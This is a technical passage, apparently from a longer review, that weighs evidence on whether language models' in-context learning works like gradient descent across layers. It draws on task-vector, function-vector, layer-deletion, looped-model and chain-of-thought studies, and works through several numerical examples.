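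Belrose and colleagues also found that questions Pythia 12B took longer to learn in pretraining tend to need more layers before its top answer stops changing. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. Depth resembles training time in this respect, but the model answered these questions zero-shot, so its layers had no demonstrations on which to reduce error. Harder questions would probably need both more training and more layers whatever the layers do.

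### Prompts with wrong or random labels

Demonstrations with false labels come closer to testing whether every layer takes a step that reduces the error on the demonstrations. If so, the false labels should pull the query's answer further from the truth in each layer. Following Halawi and colleagues (2023), Belrose and colleagues put incorrect demonstrations into prompts for SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned lens peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. Fitting the false labels would explain the fall but not the earlier rise. These models seem to work out an answer first from what they learned in pretraining, and to be affected by the false labels only in later layers.

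In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. A regression fitted to random labels would learn almost nothing about the task. The models must therefore have relied on other information in the demonstrations, such as which labels are possible and what the inputs look like.

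*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates recognizing a familiar task from learning a new mapping between inputs and labels. Models can recognize tasks without correct labels, and neither more demonstrations nor a larger model improves this ability, though both improve the learning of new mappings. If language models use gradient descent on demonstrations at all, they more likely use it to learn new mappings than to recognize familiar tasks.

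### One vector for a whole task

A rival account gives different layers different jobs. A band of layers identifies the task from the demonstrations, and later layers apply it to the query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by separating the two stages:

1. They gave the model a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, and copied the vector at the last token after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
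2. They ran the model on a real query without demonstrations, and replaced the last token's vector after layer $L$ with the copy.

They used 18 simple tasks and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and chose $L$ on separate data. The best $L$ was an intermediate layer in every model. With the task vector alone, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their prompted accuracy, while accuracy without demonstrations was only 10% to 20%. The results varied a lot by task:

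| Model and task | No demonstrations | Task vector only | Full prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 13B, capital of a country | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 13B, French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| GPT-J, last item of a list | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to French | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The layers above $L$ therefore take little more information from the demonstrations.

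Von Oswald and colleagues' construction has no task vector, because the query's answer slot holds a prediction for one particular input. In the worked example, the slot holds a prediction of 3 after the first layer when the query is 3. A query of 5 should have a prediction of 5 at that point, but copying the slot would give 3. A task vector has to represent the rule itself to work for new queries. Gradient descent could produce such a vector, but only in a version that stores the small model's weights in the activations, as Panigrahi and colleagues' TINT does.

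### The heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task. In other prompts, they shuffled the labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 most effective of 448 heads. These heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers. The sum of their average outputs is the task's function vector.

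The table gives average accuracy on six tasks after this vector was added to the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. It covers only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

| Model | Layer | Zero-shot (%) | Zero-shot with vector (%) | Shuffled labels (%) | Shuffled labels with vector (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
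| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers instead. If the vector were a correction to the answer, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, it would shift the answer by the same amount wherever they added it, because the residual stream is a sum. But it works only if enough layers remain to act on it. A fixed correction also could not produce opposites, since the same vector would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot".

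### Hiding the demonstrations partway up

Another way to find out where a model uses its demonstrations is to block attention to them from a chosen layer upwards. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) did this in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* while models translated between English and French. The table shows roughly where blocking attention stopped hurting the translations.

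| Model | Layers in the model | Demonstrations no longer needed from about layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 13–18 |

When Sia and colleagues blocked attention to the demonstrations from an early layer onward, translation quality was close to zero, and starting the block one layer later made little difference. Quality rose steeply as the starting layer moved through the middle of the model, with jumps of more than 20 points in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Starting the block even later hardly changed quality. They also tried blocking attention to the whole input, including the sentence to translate. Translation depended on that attention until much later layers, so the plateau that begins around the middle is specific to the demonstrations.

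A plateau is compatible with gradient descent, because later steps are smaller, but the first step should then help most. In the worked example, where the correct answer is 6, hiding the demonstrations after one, two or three layers gives predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25, whereas the language models gained almost nothing from their first several layers. Early layers might be combining inputs with answers, which would delay the first step. BLEU may also exaggerate the jump, since an output in the wrong language scores close to zero even if the model was close to switching to the right one.

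The results limit how many steps there can be. If LLaMA 7B extracts everything it uses from the demonstrations in its first 14 layers, any gradient descent on them must also finish within those layers. If four of those layers prepare the data and each of the others performs one step, there is room for ten steps. With the best fixed learning rate, ten steps of plain gradient descent would leave 13% of the error in the slowest-converging direction at a condition number of 10, and 82% at a condition number of 100.

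### Newer models and other tasks

In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia and colleagues later extended the experiment to code generation and to two more models, Llama 3.1 8B and StarCoder2 7B. They again found a point after which the models no longer needed to attend to the demonstrations. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, distinguish inferring an answer from expressing it in the required labels. They located these two functions in specific layers of several models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B.

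Task vectors also work in newer models, with some limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) covers Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The vectors were active mainly at the colon just before an answer. Function vectors, built with Todd and colleagues' method, did not produce zero-shot performance in the Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a simpler way to choose the heads and tests it on GPT-2. It ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text.

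Other results suggest that the task vector forms over several layers. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), task vectors become more accurate through the first part of the model, as the model gradually extracts task information from the demonstrations. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that in Gemma-2 2B, lower layers relate the demonstrations to one another, and higher layers combine them to identify the task and prepare the answer. Relating the demonstrations may matter more when some of them are ambiguous.

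Multi-step gradient descent needs such an exchange between demonstrations, because the error left on one depends on what the model has fitted to the others. But a model would also need it to interpret an ambiguous example. The exchange would be evidence of gradient descent only if it removed the part of each answer that the other demonstrations already explain.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in different layers

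If prompting works like fine-tuning, as the strong claim says, both should reshape the same layers. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models to about the accuracy the original models reached with five demonstrations in the prompt. In each layer, they clustered the prompts by the vector at the last token.

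With five demonstrations, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped the questions by subject. The match between clusters and subjects, scored from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect), peaked at 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 for the zero-shot model. In layer 4, 75 of the 77 clusters came mostly from a single subject. The early layers of the fine-tuned model looked much more like those of the zero-shot model, with fewer and less distinct clusters. In all these versions, the structure changed abruptly near layer 17 of 32. In later layers, the fine-tuned model grouped questions by answer letter more clearly than the prompted model did.

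Two models can thus be about equally accurate even though different layers have changed in each, which counts against the strong claim. But the test is loose, because Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned on a larger set of questions from all subjects, not on the five demonstrations in a prompt. The clusters by subject may also have a trivial cause. MMLU provides only five demonstration questions per subject, so if each prompt used those from its own subject, as is usual, all prompts on a subject contained the same five questions. Early layers could then group the prompts by that shared text alone.

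Fine-tuning can also be effective in the layers where prompting acts. When Sia and colleagues trained small additions to single layers for translation, the largest gains came from the layers involved in recognizing the task. Doimo and colleagues' result shows where ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes, but not where a weight change would help most.

### Whether gradient descent could produce a task vector

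Both accounts could be right, but about different layers. A few gradient steps in the lower half of a model might produce the task vector, which the upper half then applies. Hendel and colleagues call the first stage a "learning algorithm" but say they cannot explain how it forms the vector.

The lower layers run before the later ones, so they could only estimate how changing the task vector would affect the model's final error on the demonstrations. The vector could instead hold the weights of a small regression, and the lower layers can compute that regression's error exactly.

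The kind of task probably matters as well. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. After training on a small number of chains, the model identified the chain from the sequence so far, represented it as a task vector and used that vector to adjust its later layers. After training on many chains, it looked up earlier occurrences of the current state and predicted what had followed them. Neither mechanism needs a layer to correct an error left by an earlier one. Capitals and common translations are familiar from pretraining, so the task-vector experiments mostly cover the first situation and provide less evidence about how models learn new mappings.

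*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. This cannot show whether the layers perform gradient descent or simple averaging, because averaging produces such a combination, and so does any number of gradient descent steps on a linear regression from zero weights. But after more than one step, gradient descent gives the demonstrations different relative coefficients than averaging does. Suppose a prompt contains one demonstration twice and another once, the two inputs have length 1 and are at right angles, and every answer is 1. If each step adds a quarter of each remaining error times its input, the repeated demonstration has twice the other's total coefficient after one step, as in averaging, but the ratio falls to about 1.7 after two steps and approaches 1 with more.

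| After step | Weight on the repeated input | Weight on the other input | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

The ratio would stay at 2 with averaging, however many layers added to the vector, but with gradient descent it falls towards 1 because the repeated demonstration soon has less error left to fit. Researchers could repeat a demonstration in real prompts and measure whether its extra influence on the task vector shrinks from layer to layer. The second copy should be a paraphrase, because some heads might ignore repeated text, which would also reduce the ratio.

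A more direct test would be to replace the task vector before it is complete and see how the remaining layers respond. Hendel and colleagues replaced it at layer $L$, where the demonstrations had little influence left, so the replacement would need to come a few layers earlier. If the remaining layers compute errors from the weights in the vector, they should undo part of the change, and undo more when the change is larger. If they only collect information from the demonstrations, they should add the same amount as before.

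## Removing, reordering and repeating layers

Researchers can also test for repeated steps by deleting a layer, swapping two neighbouring layers or running one twice. If every layer takes the same step of one algorithm, none of these changes should do much harm. In the worked example where each layer halves the remaining error, deleting a layer removes one step, repeating a layer adds one, and swapping two changes nothing. If the layers do different jobs, the damage should vary a lot from layer to layer.

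However, the layers of a pretrained model have different weights, and a sequence of unequal steps can be fragile. The table covers three two-layer stacks on a regression with one steep direction (eigenvalue 1) and one shallow direction (eigenvalue 0.1). Each entry is the error left in the worse direction, as a share of the starting error. For deletion and repetition, the entry is for whichever layer does more harm. In GD++, the method from von Oswald and colleagues' looped model, each layer also rescales the inputs (here with $\gamma=0.5$).

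| Stack | Intact | One layer deleted | Layers swapped | One layer repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps, both at rate 1.82 | 67% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| Plain steps at rates 1.15 and 4.31 | 50% | 331% | 50% | 164% |
| GD++ at rates 1.82 and 5.88 | 38% | 488% | 266% | 35% |

Reordering plain gradient descent steps on one regression doesn't change the result, because each step multiplies the error in a given direction by a fixed factor. But a step with a high learning rate may increase the error unless another step offsets it, and the result of GD++ depends on the order of its steps. Removing a layer could therefore break a stack even if its layers carry out successive steps.

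### Deletion and swapping in pretrained models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They ran the altered models, without retraining, on a million tokens of ordinary text and measured how often the most probable next token stayed the same and how much the predicted probabilities changed.

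The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers lost less. In the middle of a model, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer left the model with predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged. Belrose and colleagues also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

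Part of this robustness may come from training. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and Lad and colleagues suspect that this made its layers more redundant. GPT-2 also has fewer parameters per layer than Pythia, so deleting a layer removes less.

Lad and colleagues interpret their results as four overlapping stages:

1. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention is most local here, with a large share going to the previous five tokens.
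2. The following layers build features. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. From about the middle of the model, many components jointly turn the features into a prediction. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common and peak at about 85% of the depth.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction, mostly through neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens.

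The catastrophic effect of removing the first layer fits the view that layers do different jobs better than the view that they repeat the same step. The middle layers could still carry out gradient descent, since some layers must prepare the data anyway. The experiment cannot settle this because it used ordinary text, in which many next words depend on grammar and the last few tokens. Removing a layer could leave those predictions intact and still destroy the benefit of demonstrations. A better measure would be the gap between accuracy with and without demonstrations after each deletion.

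The damage also depends on the task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite work in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers, with little effect on MMLU but a clear effect on mathematics. This suggests that a model's tolerance to deletion on one benchmark does little to predict its tolerance on another.

### Why tolerance to swapping proves little

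Suppose two neighbouring layers add $F_1(h)$ and $F_2(h)$ to the residual vector $h$. In the normal order, the result is $h+F_1(h)+F_2(h+F_1(h))$. If both additions are small, swapping the layers changes the result by about

$$J_2F_1-J_1F_2$$

where $J_2F_1$ is how much the output of layer 1 changes that of layer 2, and $J_1F_2$ is the reverse.

In gradient descent, both terms can be large, but they cancel. Whichever layer runs later has less error to correct, so it makes a smaller correction. If the layers are unrelated, both terms are zero, because neither layer's output depends on the other's. The four-layer network that adds up independent numbers gives the same answer with its layers in any order, although none of them corrects an error.

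Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swapping layers as evidence that some operations can be done in either order. They also suggest that residual connections turn a model into an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs combine to predict the next token. Removing one member of an ensemble does little harm. But successive steps require later layers to depend on earlier ones, so it is more informative to measure how much a later layer's output changes when an earlier layer is removed.

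### Whether later layers respond to earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and calculated the relative change in what each later layer added to the residual stream. They ran the model on ten school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and took the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that averaging would not hide a rare but important dependence.

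In the halving example, skipping layer 1 doubles the correction of every later layer, a relative change of 1. More generally, if each layer removes a share $s$ of the error in some direction, skipping one layer raises the later corrections by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. So if skipping a layer hardly changes the later corrections, that layer can be a descent step only if it removes very little error. Forty layers that each removed 2% of the remaining error would remove only 55% of the original error.

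Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama changed what the later layers computed a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, even though those layers mattered about as much for the output. The layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the prediction mostly independently, as in the network that adds numbers. This is evidence against a long run of substantial descent steps in that half. The strong dependence between layers in the first half is compatible with descent, but also with layers that build features out of earlier features.

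In another version of the experiment, closer to in-context learning, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the query attends to the demonstrations' leftover answers in every layer, so skipping an update to those answers would make the query's later corrections wrong. If the result also holds for prompts with demonstrations, any such descent must take place mainly in the lower half. Sia and colleagues found a similar limit for translation by hiding the demonstrations from all layers above a certain point.

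### Harder problems and longer prompts

To test whether harder problems use more layers, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score. If $e_l$ is the measured importance of layer $l$ for later tokens, the score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Three layers with importances 3, 2 and 1 have a score of 1.67, and reversing the importances raises it to 2.33. The researchers computed the score for MATH problems at each of the dataset's five difficulty levels and for MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of facts, using 20 examples per level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

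They also looked at individual problems in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a token's vector at a given layer with an uninformative average. If the model worked through a sum step by step, the later numbers should matter up to higher layers than the earlier ones. Instead, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly mattered after that. Belrose and colleagues found that the top answer takes more layers to settle on harder questions. This does not contradict the result, because an answer can settle later when the evidence for it is weaker, even if the model does the same work in the same layers.

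The flat depth score is evidence against step-by-step reasoning within one forward pass, but only weak evidence against gradient descent on demonstrations. If each layer carried out a descent step, the model would take the same number of steps on every prompt. Later layers would matter more on badly conditioned regressions, where early steps leave more error, but a difficult maths problem is not necessarily a badly conditioned regression.

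These comparisons varied the question but not the number of demonstrations. If input features vary equally and independently, gradient descent should need fewer steps on longer prompts, and so use fewer layers, because the condition number of the demonstrations falls from about 9 with four times as many demonstrations as features to about 1.5 with a hundred times as many. Computing the depth score for the same queries with 8, 32 and 128 demonstrations would test this.

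Csordás and colleagues also examined how a deeper model uses its extra layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model goes through the same stages as the smaller one in smaller increments. If it instead took the same steps and then continued, its middle layers should have resembled the smaller model's last ones. However, the learned maps could hide many differences between the models.

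Pretraining on text may be why models use a fixed amount of their depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on maths problems, the models did use more layers for later calculation steps. The effect was clearest in MoEUT, which applies shared layers repeatedly, and it was stronger when the models were not trained to predict the wording of the questions, which is unpredictable.

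### Training a model that repeats one layer

A looped model is the most favourable case for gradient descent because it uses the same weights at every step. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, studied one layer of linear attention that runs $L$ times on a regression prompt. They proved that, with enough demonstrations, the weights with the lowest possible training loss make the model carry out exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioning matrix close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance. They also proved that training approaches this solution when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

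This goes further than showing that suitable weights exist, but the proof leaves only two parts of the weights free, a matrix that compares inputs and a vector that mixes inputs into the answers. The model had no way to rescale its inputs, so it could not have learned GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues' looped model was able to rescale its inputs and did so.

The theorem also needs very long prompts. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, its condition on the number of demonstrations $n$ is

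$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\le\frac{1}{2^{2L}}$$

With two loops and two-dimensional inputs, $n$ must be at least 1,048,576. A single preconditioned step already solves such a regression almost perfectly, so the second step can barely improve the result. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* similarly points out that the original bound on the looped model's loss is no better than what one layer achieves without looping. It also proves a tighter bound, under which looping helps when $n$ is only somewhat larger than $d$.

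Gatmiry and colleagues also cite experiments by Yang and colleagues (2023) in which looped transformers trained on regression settled on a good solution when they ran for more loops than usual, as a convergent algorithm should. Ordinary language models do not share weights between layers, though, so these results do not show whether ordinary pretraining produces the same behavior.

### Language models with repeated layers

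Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three ways of building a language model on the same 100 billion tokens of text:

- The ordinary model had 36 separate layers from the start and about 3 billion parameters.
- The depth-grown model started with four layers. Training repeatedly duplicated the middle four, and the copies then learned independently, until the model had 36.
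- The looped model ran a block of eight layers twice, with ten ordinary layers below it and ten above. This also makes 36 layer applications, but only 28 separate layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

The grown and looped models gained more from context than the ordinary model did: their loss fell further between the early and late tokens of a text. This was partly because both predicted early tokens less well. The grown model caught up with the ordinary model at around token 1,000 and was better from there on, but the looped model still had a higher loss at the end of the text. For example, a model whose loss falls from 3.2 to 2.6 gains more than one whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, but its predictions are still worse.

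Both models were more accurate than the ordinary one on GSM8K, whether they were given no demonstrations or as many as eight. At eight, the grown model's lead had widened to about seven percentage points, but the looped model's had almost vanished, so this result is not evidence that looping helps a model make better use of demonstrations. Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

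A query passes through 36 layers in all three models, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that a model that benefits more from context takes more descent steps. At most, its steps could be more effective. In a smaller experiment, Kapl and colleagues trained models to label images of handwritten characters. They reassigned the labels in every sequence, so the models had to learn them from context. The grown and looped models learned to do this earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model, but so did an ordinary four-layer model. This suggests another explanation, because the four-layer model should have been at a disadvantage if in-context learning depended mainly on many successive steps.

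When the labels stayed fixed during training, the 12-layer model increasingly memorized them. The grown and looped models memorized less and kept more of their ability to learn new labels from context. Kapl and colleagues suggest that reusing layers keeps memorization from displacing a context-based solution. If so, repetition affects which solution a model learns, whether or not that solution is iterative.

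They also traced part of the advantage to induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four layers. Disabling induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both on tasks with demonstrations and on late tokens. An induction head can copy an answer without computing any error. On tasks with demonstrations, though, all three models depended even more on the heads that carry function vectors than on induction heads.

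Kapl and colleagues report from their earlier work that depth-grown models can benefit from repeating layers at inference. This is consistent with layers refining a result, but the layers in these models started as copies of one another, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary models.

### Extra passes over the context

In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increase the amount of computation by having their models pause after every 256 tokens and run extra passes over those tokens, which the researchers call sleep. These passes revise the stored keys and values that later tokens will attend to. There are no extra passes with $N=1$, one with $N=2$, and three with $N=4$.

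This design removes two obstacles to gradient descent in a language model. During sleep, each token can attend to later tokens in the same window, so every demonstration there can use information from all the others. Each pass also feeds the top layer's output back into the bottom layer, so the lower layers can use what the upper layers have computed.

The largest models had 1.2 billion parameters, and the main comparison used versions trained on 32 billion tokens. On recent code outside the training data, the models with $N=2$ and $N=4$ matched the ordinary model's loss with 2.10 and 2.39 times fewer tokens of context. In another test, Lee and colleagues replaced the sentiment labels in SST-2 with "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the labels from the demonstrations. The ordinary model soon gained little from further examples, while the models with sleep kept improving.

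Extra computation evidently helped these models use context. Lee and colleagues mention multi-step gradient descent as one motivation for their design, but they did not test whether the passes carry it out. Most of the saving in context came from the first extra pass, and on some tasks the model with one extra pass matched or beat the model with three. Diminishing returns would be expected from gradient descent, but also from many other forms of computation.

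The advantage over the ordinary model was greatest just after each sleep and then shrank until the next one, which suggests something less like gradient descent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the passes prepare information for the tokens about to come, which are easier to anticipate than distant ones, whereas a better fit to the demonstrations should help with any later query on the same task. But the advantage could also shrink for a simpler reason, since the newest tokens in the context have not yet gone through a sleep.

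The comparison also does not hold computation constant. Training with $N$ passes takes about $N$ times as much computation, and an ordinary model might have improved with that much extra training or a larger size. Prompts with some wrong labels could distinguish gradient descent from other computation, because each extra descent step should fit the wrong labels more closely. Such prompts would also test the strong claim.

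### Descent steps written as tokens

A model can also take successive gradient steps in the text it generates. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, a single layer of linear attention has to output the weights of a regression. Without intermediate tokens, the best it can do is one gradient step with a learning rate of $n/(n+d+1)$. With $n=40$ demonstrations and $d=10$ input dimensions, this leaves on average 22% of the squared error. If the model can generate intermediate tokens, each one can hold the current estimate of the weights, and the next pass takes another step from there. The number of steps needed for a near-exact answer grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

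The paper proves that training can find this solution, but the model was trained on sequences of gradient steps, so it learned to imitate descent. Pretraining text, by contrast, contains few passages that spell out the steps of an optimization.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, drop the step-by-step training. Their model learns to predict the weights in one step, and they apply this step repeatedly only at test time. If $S$ is the unscaled covariance of the demonstrations' inputs, $\alpha$ the number of demonstrations per input dimension and $A$ the learned update matrix, the error after $t$ steps is

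$$w-\hat w_t=\Big(I-\frac{1}{\alpha}AS\Big)^t w$$

In most of the analysis, $A$ is the only trainable part of the model, so every update is a rescaled gradient by design. Whether repeating the update helps depends on how many different tasks the model was pretrained on. With too few, $A$ amplifies the error in some directions, and further steps eventually make the estimate worse, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking. The table gives the threshold from their formula for answers without noise.

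| Demonstrations per input dimension | Pretraining tasks per dimension needed to avoid overthinking | Error after many steps, above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | Stays above zero |
| 2 | 3.5 | Approaches zero |
| 4 | 1.6 | Approaches zero |

In the first row, the demonstrations do not contain enough information to determine the weights. With ten pretraining tasks per dimension, the squared error would level off at 56% of its starting value, no matter how many steps the model took. In the other two rows, the error falls exponentially above the threshold and much more slowly exactly at it. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same qualitative behaviour in trained models with softmax attention.

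The same arithmetic applies if a model loops a layer instead of generating tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues repeated their trained layer with full-sized updates, it diverged for a similar reason.

When a model generates tokens, its depth no longer limits the number of steps it can take. A regression with a condition number of 100 can require 346 steps of plain gradient descent, which do not fit into one forward pass of a 24-layer model, but a one-layer model could take them over 346 tokens. The models in these two papers write a full vector of numbers into each token. A language model has a harder task because it has to express its intermediate results in words and digits, and it loses any precision it does not write down, except for what later tokens can read from its earlier activations.
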